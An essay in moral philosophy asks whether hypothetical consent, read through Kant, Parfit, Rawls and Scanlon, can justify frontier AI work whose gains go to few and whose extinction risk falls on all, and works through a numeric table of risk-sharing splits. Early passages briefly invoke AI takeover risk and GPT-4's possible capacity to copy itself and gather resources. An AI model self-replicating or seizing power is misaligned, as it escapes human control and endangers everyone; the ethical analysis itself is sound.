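# Who Profits from Frontier AI and Who Bears Its Catastrophic Risk: The Kantian Objection and Hypothetical Consent

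## The problem: gains for some, risk for all, and no one asked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A handful of companies do most of that work. If it goes well, their shareholders, the countries that host them and early adopters may take most of the gains. If it goes badly enough, the systems could kill everyone, including people who have never owned shares in an AI company or used a chatbot. The mismatch is the gap between the group that gains from an activity and the group that bears its risk.

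Nobody has asked the world's population whether it agrees to this. Defenders of the work can reply that people would agree if they were asked and reasoned well. This reply replaces actual consent with hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would or could give under stated conditions. Whether hypothetical consent is enough when the gains are so unequal is a question for moral philosophy, and much of the argument starts from a rule that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant set down in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785).

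The debate assumes that there is some risk of extinction, because people can probably build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, perhaps soon, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that such machines have the goals their makers intend. Nobody knows how large the risk is. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. For a population of eight billion, that means 800 million to two billion expected deaths. Häggström himself puts the risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", though he grants that others dispute this and that no reliable estimates exist.

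### The Trinity test

Something similar happened on July 16, 1945, when the United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in New Mexico. Its builders had to develop virtually every part of the test from scratch, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021). Some of them had wondered whether the heat might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes a remark, usually credited to Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

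Physicists calculated that the burning air would lose energy to radiation faster than the reaction could supply it. Inside Science treats those calculations as settling the matter. Häggström, however, notes that three of the physicists ended their report on the calculations by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and the experiments behind it were thin. The report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so it can't show exactly what anyone believed on the morning of the explosion. But it suggests that the people who had studied the question most closely still didn't consider it fully settled.

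The American government wanted the bomb tested at Trinity to end the war, but the risk of igniting the atmosphere, however small, also fell on people in neutral countries who had no idea the project existed. Secrecy alone ruled out asking them. Nobody asked the residents of eastern New Mexico either, who faced a real danger from the fallout. Igniting the atmosphere turned out to be physically impossible, and the physicists had a calculation suggesting this. AI developers have no comparable calculation. Häggström notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 even though its technical report described the model as only probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for more research on the risk.

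### Who holds which role

According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, one common definition of risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This number leaves out who would be harmed and who profits. Sven Ove Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts people into three roles: the risk-exposed, the beneficiary and the decision-maker. One person can hold several roles at once, and the method includes looking for ethically troubling combinations. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies the roles to nuclear power and restates seven accompanying questions. The questions include how far the risk-exposed benefit, how far they decide on their own exposure, and whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure.

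The same roles apply fairly well to frontier AI. The head of a leading laboratory holds all three, since he decides, gains wealth and standing, and would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. An ordinary shareholder gains and runs the risk but decides very little. A user also gains, perhaps a great deal, but has a say only as one of the customers who keep the companies in business. A farmer with no internet connection only runs the risk. She may benefit later, if AI brings cheaper medicine or better seed, but other people control whether that happens.

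The director of a nuclear power company can live far from the reactor, but the leaders of an AI laboratory, like everyone else, cannot live out of range of extinction. A defender of the laboratories can point out that sharing the danger gives these leaders a reason for care that a distant factory owner lacks. But two people can face the same danger with very different reasons to accept it. Someone who stands to become a billionaire if the gamble succeeds might sensibly take odds that the farmer would refuse.

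### Why not just ask?

Häggström's paper opens with a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out at the time of writing. Unlike in the taxi, the odds are unknown, the stakes are vastly greater, and the people at risk haven't been asked. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The point about stakes is the weakest, because GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, so higher stakes strengthen the case for restraint only if the possible harm has grown faster than the possible good.

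The taxi case also lacks the mismatch between who gains and who bears the risk, because everyone in the taxi gets the five minutes. Suppose instead that the driver earns a bonus for arriving early and the passengers are in no hurry. Their chance of dying is the same as before, but now they have no reason to say yes. This version shows what is wrong with taking a large risk for somebody else's gain, while the original shows only what is wrong with taking it for a small one.

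One way to seek permission is through informed consent, the medical rule under which a patient learns what a treatment involves and may refuse it. Häggström considers extending this rule to AI but abandons the idea, for a reason he takes from Hansson. If every affected person had a veto, a single refusal among eight billion would stop the project. Nearly every other large project would stop too, and Häggström adds that the technological progress which has created so much wealth would grind to a halt. If people had no veto, those who refused would bear the risk anyway, so the rule would no longer be informed consent. Nobody could live under a rule against imposing even everyday risks without explicit consent. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, gives the example of driving down a street, which puts the residents at some risk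 without their explicit consent.

Even without the veto problem, a request for consent would be hard to word. People can't give informed consent to a probability that no one knows, and small children and people not yet born can't answer at all. It is also unclear what people would be agreeing to, since accepting the risk from one model doesn't mean accepting the risk from a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risk accumulates. At 2 percent per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases.

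Häggström falls back on democratic consent. He argues that the companies' plans would upend the labour market and most of society even without a catastrophe, and that pressing on without a democratic mandate looks like an injustice to everyone. A proper mandate would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understand it, and he finds neither. This fallback is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because outvoted people still bear the risk, which was Hansson's original complaint. The leading companies are also American, so the election most likely to bind them would exclude more than nine in ten of the people whose lives are at stake.

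Häggström concludes that the companies should stop. Anyone who wants them to continue, and who admits that nobody asked the people at risk, needs some other justification. The natural candidate is hypothetical consent, which has worked well as a justification in emergencies. If a passer-by gives CPR to an unconscious jogger, hardly anyone would call it wrong, and the obvious explanation is that the jogger would have agreed. But the jogger can't speak, there is no time to wait, and she is the one who benefits. Most of the people at risk from frontier AI are able to answer, and the benefit may go to someone else.

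### Kant's rule and the lying promise

Kant's formula of humanity requires, roughly, that you treat every person, yourself included, as someone whose own purposes count, and never only as a tool for yours. The word "only" matters because people use each other all the time without doing wrong. In an example of Kant's that Kleingeld mentions in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, a client uses a mason to get a house and the mason uses the client to earn money.

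To show what the rule forbids, Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him". He has agreed to a loan that does not exist, and if he saw through the promise, he could no longer accept it as one. He also cannot share the borrower's purpose, which is to get the money and keep it. Later philosophers have drawn several quite different tests of consent from these two ideas, that the other person cannot agree and that he cannot share the purpose.

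The lying promise in the example is wrong however the gains are divided. It would be just as wrong if the lender were rich and the borrower desperate. Basing a complaint about unequal gains on this example therefore takes further argument, and Kant's remarks elsewhere about a war tax are more relevant.

It is also doubtful whether a rule about using people covers bystanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an account on which using someone requires intentionally doing something to them in order to reach one's goal. On that account, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will be hurt, does not use the bystanders. The farmer is in the same position as those bystanders, because no laboratory needs her to be in danger in order to build anything. (People whose writing went into training data are a harder case, and the encyclopedia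 leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using the person.) The Kantian objection should therefore probably rely on the other half of the formula, the demand to treat everyone as an end, which a person can violate without using anybody, for instance by showing contempt.

### The objection, premise by premise

Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Without actual consent, only hypothetical consent could justify exposing everyone to the risk.
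2. Whether a person would consent depends on what that person stands to gain.
3. The gains go to few people and the risk goes to all.
4. So the appeal to hypothetical consent fails, and the exposure is unjustified.

Kant's texts and later arguments about consent bear on the first premise, which can be challenged from two opposite sides. Kleingeld reads Kant as demanding genuine, actual consent, and as requiring anyone who uses another person to make the use conditional on it. She imagines a genocidal dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, happens to agree, but the dictator would have gone ahead regardless, so the prisoner's agreement does not justify the experiment. If Kleingeld is right, a laboratory that uses people, and would do so whatever they said, cannot justify this by showing that they would have agreed. Theories of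 risk provide the opposite challenge. Hansson, for example, allows some exposure to risk without consent if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

The second premise depends on what consent is supposed to reflect. If it reflects a person's prospects, formal models of who would rationally accept the risk are the right evidence. But if what matters is whether force or deceit has taken away the person's chance to refuse, as with the lender, the size of the gain may hardly matter.

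The third premise is a factual claim, supported by data on who has gained so far and surveys of what people expect for themselves. It is also ambiguous. "The gains go to few" could mean that most people get a much smaller share than the shareholders do, or that most people get too little to make the risk worth running. The farmer might receive a thousandth of what an early investor receives and still find the risk worth running, if her share includes a cure for the disease that would otherwise have killed her. In that case she has a reason to say yes, and the objector has to explain why she could still reasonably refuse the terms. If she gets nothing, the objector doesn't need to explain this. Schemes for sharing the proceeds matter because they could make the risk worthwhile for her without changing the risk itself.

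## What Kant wrote about consent and unequal burdens

The Kantian objection to frontier AI applies Kant's ideas to something he never considered, a technology that might kill everyone. It takes its idea of consent from the *Groundwork*, where he wrote about how people may treat one another. Its idea that a burden can be unfair because of how it falls on different people has more support in two political essays of the 1790s, where he wrote about the burdens a government may place on a whole people.

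### Sharing an end

In Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation, Kant writes that a lender deceived by a lying promise cannot "contain the end of this action", meaning that he cannot share the borrower's purpose. Kant finds the wrong even more obvious in attacks on people's freedom and property. A thief can't suppose that the owner of a purse shares the purpose of taking it.

This idea connects consent to the division of gains, because it is easier to share a purpose if you benefit from it. If a laboratory builds AI to cure diseases and make food cheaper, the farmer with no internet connection could easily want that too. She has no obvious reason to want what the laboratory is doing if its purpose is to make its shareholders rich. Real laboratories presumably have both purposes, so whether she can share the purpose of their work depends partly on which one explains what they do.

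Still, people can share a purpose even when they have less reason to. They often adopt purposes that bring them nothing, as when a childless taxpayer wants good schools. Kant requires only that others be able to share the end, and the farmer, unlike the lender, would not have to want her own loss to do so. The *Groundwork* therefore supports the fairly modest claim that unequal gains remove one reason she might have had for saying yes, but it doesn't show that she couldn't say yes.

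Kant also treats stinginess as a lesser failing than wronging someone. He writes that humanity might survive if nobody contributed anything to other people's happiness, so long as nobody deliberately took anything away from it. He thinks this falls short of fully treating others as ends, since people should also adopt one another's purposes as far as they can. But he calls that duty "meritorious", whereas the lying promise violates a strict duty. A company that keeps its profits to itself violates at most the meritorious duty. Kant doesn't explain here why keeping the profits would make it wrong to endanger people, so the objector has to.

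Kant also does not think that an act is wrong whenever the person it affects would refuse it. In a footnote, he rejects the golden rule as a basic principle, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him. The farmer's refusal alone would not show that endangering her is wrong, just as the criminal's refusal does not show that punishing him is wrong. Unlike the criminal, she has done nothing to deserve the danger, but that is a separate fact from her refusal. Kant's argument offers little help on danger itself. He mentions the question of exposing one's own life to danger in order to preserve it, but says he will leave it out.

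### The original contract

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant offers a way to judge laws that the people living under them never agreed to. He imagines an original contract in which a whole people unites to form a state. This contract is an idea that obliges legislators to make only laws that could have come from the united will of the whole people. Kant insists that it does not exist as a historical fact and could not.

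Kant says a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. If they possibly could, we have a duty to consider it just, even if they would probably refuse in their present state of mind. So a poll can't settle whether frontier AI passes this test, because most people might reject something they could possibly agree to, and because Kant thinks some agreements are void even when people make them. For instance, a person can't sign away all his rights, since he would lose the right to make contracts, including the one he had just made.

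Kant's example of a law that fails the test of hypothetical consent is one that makes a certain class of subjects hereditary rulers. He argues that being born is not something a person does, so it can't give anyone a higher or lower standing before the law. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he adds that nobody can be sure a person born to a rank will merit it, so a people that granted rank by birth might give command to someone with no merit.

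Kant's example of a law that a whole people could agree to is a war tax levied on all subjects in proportion, presumably to their means. The tax may be oppressive and the subjects may think the war unnecessary, but Kant denies that they are entitled to judge this, since the war may be unavoidable and the tax indispensable. If the state instead taxes some estate owners and exempts others of the same class, he argues, a whole people could never agree to the law, because an unequal distribution of burdens "can never be considered just".

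What Kant's test permits depends on how strictly one reads "possibly". At one point Kant says that a law, however painful, is in harmony with right as long as it isn't self-contradictory to suppose that an entire people agrees to it. Taken literally, this would permit almost any law, including one that sets up the hereditary ruling class, because a people who revere their nobles could agree to it without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* proposes a stricter reading, on which the agreement must be rational, unanimous and based on a fair distribution of burdens and rights, whatever particular people want. On this reading, no information could make it rational for outsiders to accept fewer privileges than the ruling class, but information about an enemy's plans might lead everyone to accept the tax.

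The stricter reading fits Kant's examples much better. It also builds a standard of fairness into the test, so the test can't be used to prove to a doubter that a given division is unfair. Later philosophers, among them Onora O'Neill, Christine Korsgaard, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, have differed on what people could and could not agree to.

Kant never asks whether each taxpayer benefits overall. A man whose land the enemy would never have reached still owes his share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kant with Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, who justify the state by its benefit to each person who joins it, whereas Kant justifies it by the freedom of everyone under common laws. This is awkward for the Kantian objection to frontier AI because its second premise, that a person's consent depends on what that person stands to gain, seems closer to Hobbes than to Kant.

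### Unequal wealth and other people's happiness

Kant does not say that unequal gains make a law unjust, as unfair burdens do. Equality before the law, he writes, is "perfectly consistent with the utmost inequality" in what people own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this equality as formal. Everyone can call on the state to enforce the law on their behalf, and every rank is open to anyone who can reach it. A rich man may not pass his rank on to his children, but he may leave them a fortune, even if considerable inequality builds up over the generations.

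Kant's view mostly favors the shareholders. He lists talent, industry and good fortune as the proper ways to rise, and an early investor in an AI company probably had some of each. But he holds that people at the bottom do have a complaint if somebody else's irresistible will keeps them there, rather than their own failings or circumstances for which they can't blame others.

Kant also asks how anyone could rightfully have acquired more land than he can cultivate with his own hands, and how so many people who might have owned land ended up serving someone else in order to live. He sets these questions aside, adding only that the law must not give large owners a permanent privilege or let only an arbitrarily chosen class acquire land. The questions would matter for AI fortunes too, since AI systems learned from writing that millions of other people produced.

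Kant's attack on paternal government gives the objector more support. He says that a government that treats its subjects like children who can't tell what is good for them is the greatest despotism imaginable, even if it means well. Each person may seek happiness in his own way, provided he leaves others the same freedom. A defender of the laboratories who says that AI will bring cures and plenty, so anyone reasoning well would accept the risk, is deciding for other people what their happiness is worth. The farmer may think she has enough already and care most that her grandchildren live, and she can decline the risk for that reason without reasoning badly.

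But the same thought limits what better terms could achieve. If the fact that a gamble would be good for the farmer doesn't give anyone the right to force it on her, then raising her share of the winnings doesn't either. A larger share makes the offer more attractive, but she still hasn't accepted it.

Kant does allow laws that promote prosperity when the state needs them to stay strong against its enemies. His example is restrictions on imports. He says the aim of such laws is to keep the people in existence as a commonwealth, not to make them happy against their will.

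### Extinction risk as a tax on everyone

Extinction would kill everyone. In that respect, the risk resembles the war tax on all subjects more than the levy that exempts some estate owners. If an equal burden were enough to pass Kant's test, the risk would pass.

However, the tax was just partly because the war might be unavoidable and the tax indispensable. A defender of the laboratories therefore has to name a purpose that the whole people might need. Greater comfort doesn't qualify, given what Kant says about happiness. The best candidate is probably defence, on the argument that if one country's laboratories stop, a hostile country's will build the same systems and use them to dominate everyone else.

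That argument has the same form as Kant's case of an unavoidable war. Its weakness is that every competitor can use it, so the race is unavoidable only while they all keep competing. Kant saw this pattern in standing armies, whose readiness for war provokes other states into competing without limit. He argued that states should eventually abolish these armies rather than treat the competition as a lasting excuse for taking part in it.

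A tax also leaves the taxpayers alive. Kant justifies measures for prosperity by the need to keep the people in existence, and that need can hardly justify risking their existence. In *Perpetual Peace* he absolutely forbids a war of extermination, which would bring peace only in "the vast burial ground of the human race". Both sides might perish in such a war, so equal exposure to the danger doesn't make it acceptable to him.

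This is the closest Kant comes to a verdict on extinction, and it gives limited support to the case against the laboratories. He is writing about the use of assassins, poisoners and spies, which he believed would inevitably lead to a war of extermination. He doesn't say how he would judge a 10 percent chance of extinction, or a one-in-a-million chance. A rule against taking any chance of extinction would forbid many things he allows, probably including ordinary wars.

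Kant's discussion of churches may offer a better argument. He argues that a people may not declare its religious doctrines permanent, because this would stop its descendants from correcting past mistakes. A ruler may not do so either, because a legislator may not impose on a people what the people could not impose on itself. The reasoning seems to apply with even more force to extinction, which would rule out every future correction. This extension goes beyond anything Kant wrote, and the analogy is imperfect because his argument concerns descendants who would have to live under the permanent church, and extinction would leave no descendants.

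### Gains as a privilege of rank

A large holding in an AI company is not much like a noble title, so the objector gets little support from the example of the hereditary ruling class, in which an advantage for a few does make a law unjust. Shares are property, which Kant lets people accumulate and leave to their children, and they don't in themselves place the owner above anyone before the law.

The comparison with hereditary privilege is stronger if AI becomes as capable as its makers hope. Suppose AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Talent and hard work would then earn very little, and a person's position in life might depend mostly on whether her parents had owned shares. Kant objected to hereditary privilege because it holds people and their descendants back indefinitely, whatever their merit. Great fortunes could do the same without any law conferring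 a title. Kant could reply that nobody is to blame for this, but the reply would be weak if a few companies had brought it about on purpose and legislators had let them.

Kant's point about birth concerns the legal standing of fellow subjects within one state, so it doesn't require wealth to flow across borders. One could try to extend it to other countries, since a child whose parents live outside the country that captures the gains has done nothing to deserve a smaller share, but that would go beyond what Kant argued.

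Even where the comparison with hereditary rank holds, it does not bear on extinction, because a hereditary caste of AI owners would be unjust even if the technology were perfectly safe. The objector wanted to show that it is wrong to risk some people's lives for other people's gain, but the comparison supports only a complaint about the gain.

### A tax whose proceeds go to a few

Kant doesn't discuss the kind of tax that the AI case may most resemble, one that falls fairly on everyone and enriches a few. A prince might levy a war tax in exact proportion to his subjects' means and give the money to three friends. Kant's objection to sparing some estate owners doesn't apply, because everyone pays, and the friends' new wealth looks like one more inequality of possessions, which he allows. Yet it is hard to believe that a whole people could agree to such a tax. The ordinary war tax passed Kant's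 test because the war might make it indispensable, and a war doesn't require gifts to the prince's friends.

Suppose instead that the three friends make cannon and get equally rich. If the state needs the cannon, and cannon cost this much, the tax passes Kant's test. So the tax in the first version is unjust because the people are paying for something the war doesn't require, not because a few people get rich from it.

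If something that everyone might need can't be had without huge private profits, the unequal division doesn't make agreement impossible. But if investors would have funded the same systems for a tenth of the profit, the other nine tenths resemble the prince's presents. The worst case is that companies skip safety work to beat each other to market. Part of the danger then exists only because of the private gains, and it is difficult to see how a whole people could agree to that part. This argument follows Kant's method, but he didn't make it himself.

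Kant comes nearest to the mismatch between gains and risk in a passage about war in *Perpetual Peace*. He writes that a ruler who owns the state can declare war as lightly as he would arrange a pleasure party, because he loses none of his banquets, hunts or country houses. His subjects fight the war and pay for it. Kant adds, with some sarcasm, that the splendour of a sovereign consists in having thousands ready to sacrifice themselves for something that doesn't concern them. This is close to the complaint that the farmer can't share the shareholders' purpose.

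The analogy between Kant's ruler and the head of an AI laboratory is imperfect, because the ruler stays safe at home during a war, while the head of a laboratory would be exposed to an AI catastrophe. Kant recommends a constitution under which war requires the citizens' consent, not a more even division of the spoils. He reasons that people who would have to fight in a war and pay for it will be slow to start one.

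### Companies are not legislators

All of these comparisons treat an AI company as if it were a government. Kant wrote his test for legislators, who already have authority over a people and need a standard for using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even a single ruler could represent the people by adopting their point of view. A chief executive can adopt that point of view too, but he has no authority over the people to begin with, and adopting it doesn't give him any. Kant uses hypothetical consent to restrain people in office, so using it to justify the actions of people outside office requires a further argument.

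The deference Kant demands toward rulers doesn't extend to companies either. He says that subjects who think a tax unjust must still pay it and may only object publicly. He forbids rebellion even against a ruler who has broken the original contract. These doctrines are harsh even when applied to states, and they don't oblige anyone to defer to a company about whether its product is worth the danger.

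The test can apply to the laws under which the companies work. One can ask whether a whole people could agree to a legislature's decision to permit frontier AI. But by "a whole people" Kant means the people of one state. (He also gave the vote only to adult men who were their own masters, which left out women, servants and labourers.) The farmer may well live under a different legislature, in which case the test as Kant wrote it doesn't include her.

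Another of Kant's tests doesn't depend on who is acting. In *Perpetual Peace*, he says that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the agent could not announce the principle behind it without defeating his own purpose. The laboratories do fairly well on this test. Dario Amodei, for example, has publicly estimated the risk, and Anthropic has kept building. But Kant warns that passing the test doesn't show that a plan is just, since someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his intentions.

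Kant wrote about people who endanger each other across borders. The peoples of the earth have become so closely connected, he writes, that a violation of rights in one place is felt everywhere. In a note he argues that all people who can affect one another must live under some civil constitution. On his account, a neighbour who shares no law with me wrongs me by the constant threat he poses, even if he never attacks, and I may demand that he join me under a common law or move away. Nobody can move out of range of an extinction risk, so a common law is the only option left. For states, Kant proposed a looser league, based on a real agreement between its members but without the power to coerce them. If that reasoning extends to AI, the companies and their governments should be seeking an actual agreement with the people they endanger, and an imagined agreement is a poor substitute when nobody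 has tried to reach a real one.

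## What each consent test requires of the division of gains

Kant didn't say in what sense a deceived lender "cannot" agree to a false promise or share its purpose. Later philosophers have answered this differently, and a defender of the laboratories could appeal to any of four tests. The possibility test requires that people be in a position to agree or refuse. The shared-end test requires that they be able to adopt the action's purpose as their own. The net-gain test requires that each person's prospects be better with the activity than without it. The fair-terms test requires that each person could accept the division of gains and burdens as fair, given the other divisions available.

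Unequal gains matter a great deal under the fair-terms test and hardly at all under the possibility test, which stays closest to Kant's lender.

### The possibility test

Onora O'Neill set out the possibility test in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). For O'Neill, what matters is whether the other person could have agreed or refused at all, and force and deceit take that chance away. She rejects actual consent as a standard because people may agree to a proposal without noticing the part of it that matters morally. She rejects hypothetical consent because a standard based on what fully rational people would accept could excuse forcing real people for the sake of their supposedly more rational selves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a repairman gets a customer to authorise an expensive repair by lying about what is wrong with her refrigerator, so she has no chance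 to refuse the deception even though she agrees to the repair.

A lopsided division of gains doesn't by itself make an arrangement fail the possibility test. The repairman's deception would have been the same if the repair had been cheap. And a person can have every chance to refuse and still accept terrible terms. The encyclopedia describes a mother who can't afford a good education for her children, and a rich man who offers to pay for excellent schools if she will be his personal slave. He tells no lies, and he doesn't threaten to make her worse off than if they had never met. If the bargain is wrong, as most people would say, the reason can't be force or deceit.

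Frontier AI may fail this test for another reason. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, names two conditions of possible assent: knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings. The farmer may have neither. But Korsgaard is mainly concerned with acts that succeed only because the other person is ignorant or powerless. If a lender sees through a lying promise and hands over the money anyway, he is making a gift and the lie hasn't worked. By contrast, if everyone understood the risk and had the power to stop the laboratories but let them carry on, the laboratories would still be building AI. People could therefore agree to the work itself, and their complaint is that nobody has given them the chance to do so.

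In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) argues that this complaint, taken as a general rule, would also condemn permissible acts. In a case he calls Earthquake, collapsing wreckage has trapped you and a stranger, and rescuers can save either her life or your leg. They may save her life without asking you. And when an act affects many people, at most one of them can have the final choice over it. This supports Hansson's point about vetoes, but it doesn't show that the laboratories may proceed without asking anybody. Either way, the division of profits makes no difference, because the farmer would have exactly as much power to stop the companies if they gave every dollar away.

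Maastricht University's *What is coercion?* (2025) presents a theory on which some take-it-or-leave-it prices prevent genuine consent. Suppose a man would sell his bicycle for $50 but insists on $75, and the buyer would happily pay either price. On this theory, the buyer can genuinely consent only at $50. The theory's main application is to sweatshops, where desperate workers genuinely consent only if they get the highest wage their employer can afford while staying in business.

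On this theory, unequal gains can invalidate consent whenever investors hold out for more than they need. But the theory would also treat much ordinary haggling as close to coercion, and a buyer who accepts a high price still seems to have agreed to it. Profit can still matter indirectly, because a company that stands to make a fortune has more reason to play down the danger, and that deceit would invalidate the consent.

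### The shared-end test

For Korsgaard, sharing an end requires more than wanting the same result. She imagines a thief who steals something you were going to give him. You both wanted him to have it, but he still used you, because the way he got it left you no chance to choose. On this reading, the shared-end test is almost the same as the possibility test, and dividing the gains more evenly doesn't help anyone pass it. The test also applies mainly to people who contribute to a project, so it leaves out the farmer, as the rule against using people probably does.

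The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, on which a person can't share your end if your success would defeat some end of hers that she won't give up. A patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding can't share the purpose of a doctor who wants to remove his heart and lungs. This reading makes the division of gains relevant, but not the risk of extinction. No laboratory is trying to kill everyone, so its success doesn't conflict with the farmer's wish to stay alive. But if a company means to do all of a translator's work with software and keep the proceeds, she can't share that purpose without helping to defeat her own goal of supporting herself. Perhaps she could share it if she received part of the proceeds.

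Competition is a problem for this reading. Two players who both want to finish the year ranked first can't share each other's purpose, yet neither does anything wrong by trying to win. A company that takes the translator's customers by offering something cheaper might claim to be in the same position, although the players, unlike the translator, chose to compete.

The result also depends on which purpose is considered. A man who makes a false promise to get a loan may want the money to cure cancer, and the lender would be glad to see cancer cured. That doesn't excuse the promise, so this account of the test uses the purpose closest to the act. A laboratory therefore can't pass just by naming the cures it hopes AI will bring. Its closest purpose may be to finish a more capable system before its competitors do, and the farmer could share that purpose only if she had some reason to want this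 company to win.

### The net-gain test

People who say that everyone would accept the risk if they reasoned well usually have something like the net-gain test in mind. A small example, with invented figures for risks and profits, shows what the test requires.

In a simple example, 100 people each value their own life at 100 units. A project has a 2 percent chance of killing them all and a 98 percent chance of yielding 1,000 units for them to divide. Each person's expected loss from the risk of death is 2 units. Someone whose share is *x* units therefore has an expected net gain of 0.98*x* − 2 units, and breaks even when the share is slightly more than 2 units.

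| Division if the project succeeds | Each of the 99 nets | The remaining person nets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split: 10 units each | +7.8 | +7.8 |
| 901–1 split: 901 to one person, 1 to each of the others | −1.0 | +881.0 |
| 604–4 split: 604 to one person, 4 to each of the others | +1.9 | +589.9 |

All three divisions have the same total value, 780 units after subtracting the risk. But the 99 have good reason to refuse the 901–1 split, since one unit doesn't make up for a 2 percent chance of dying. Under the 604–4 split they come out ahead, even though one person gets 151 times as much as anybody else. That person could take almost 800 units before the others stopped gaining. A project fails the net-gain test when somebody's share is too small to make up for that person's risk, and inequality alone doesn't make it fail.

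The size of the risk matters just as much. At a 4 percent risk, a share of 4 units would no longer be enough. Above about 9 percent, even an equal share of 10 units would be too small, so no division could leave everybody better off, and reducing the shareholders' share would not solve the problem.

The example also assumes that people care only about their own lives and judge gambles by their average outcome. If the farmer cares most about her grandchildren, she would lose far more than 100 units from extinction, and even the equal split might not be enough for her to consent.

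Parfit's own principle is wider than the net-gain test because it also counts reasons other than a person's own benefit. He holds that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) gives the later wording from his book *On What Matters*, which requires that people would have sufficient reasons to allow the act if the choice were in their power. In Earthquake, you lose a leg if the stranger is saved, so under the net-gain test you couldn't agree to her rescue. Parfit thinks you could, because her death would be so much worse than your injury. You could also rationally refuse. But if the stranger is young and has a good life ahead of her, she could not rationally agree to die to save your leg. Saving her is therefore the only choice you could both rationally accept.

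Applied to AI, this means that what the gains are matters, as well as who gets them. The farmer might have sufficient reason to accept a tiny extra risk so that a million strangers survive cancer, even if the treatment never reaches her village. It is much harder to see why she would have sufficient reason to accept the same risk so that an investor can buy a fourth house. She gains nothing in either case, so both fail the net-gain test.

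Because the principle is this wide, satisfying it proves less. Someone who has sufficient reason to agree may also have sufficient reason to refuse, so a defender can't use the principle to show that the farmer would say yes. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent III* (2011), a commentary on the book, points out that on Parfit's view people can rationally consent to things that are morally wrong, so passing the principle doesn't make an act right. Parfit also assumes that people know all the relevant facts, but nobody knows the size of the risk from AI.

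In a revised version of the principle, Parfit considers whether people could rationally consent in advance, with no right to withdraw their consent later. You could rationally do so in Earthquake, where stopping the rescue halfway might be dangerous. It is less clear that anyone could do so for a series of increasingly capable AI systems, since each new one may bring evidence that the danger is greater than people thought.

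### The fair-terms test

Under the 604–4 split, each of the 99 gains 1.9 units but may still feel cheated, because an equal split would have given them 7.8. This complaint fits most naturally under the fair-terms test, whose best-known versions come from John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon.

Rawls wrote about the institutions of a whole society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but his reasoning carries over fairly easily. Korsgaard summarises his most general principle as requiring a society to distribute all its goods equally unless an unequal distribution benefits everyone, especially the people who get least. She regards an inequality that does nothing for those people as oppression. The comparison is with equal sharing, not with having no project at all. The person who takes 604 units would therefore have to show that her large share helps the others. She might be able to show this if she would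 have refused to build anything for less, since the others are better off with 4 units each than with nothing. But if she would have built it for 100 units, the others could have had about 9 each, and her other 504 units did nothing for them.

Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing which position in society they would hold. If one of the 100 chose this way and cared only about her average prospects, she would be indifferent between the three divisions, since each is worth an average of 7.8 units to someone equally likely to be any of the 100. She would therefore accept the 901–1 split, under which 99 people lose. Rawls thought people in this position would instead protect themselves against ending up at the bottom, which would lead them to choose the equal split. The project is the same in both cases, but the imagined people choose differently, so a defender who claims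 that everyone would agree has to explain how these people choose and why.

Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), concerns objections. An act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide what is reasonable, one compares each person's objection to a principle with other people's objections to the alternatives. (His followers disagree about whether to judge by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards, which matters a great deal for risks.)

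Each of the 99 can object that the 604–4 split leaves them 5.9 units worse off than equal sharing would. The person who takes 604 can object that equal sharing would leave her 582 units worse off. If only the size of the loss counted, her objection would be much stronger. But equal sharing would leave her no worse off than anyone else, so the strength of her objection depends on her claim to the 604 units. She can say that she built the AI, and the others can reply that she put their lives at risk to build it. People who disagree about property will disagree about who is right, but telling the 99 that they still come out ahead doesn't adequately answer their objection.

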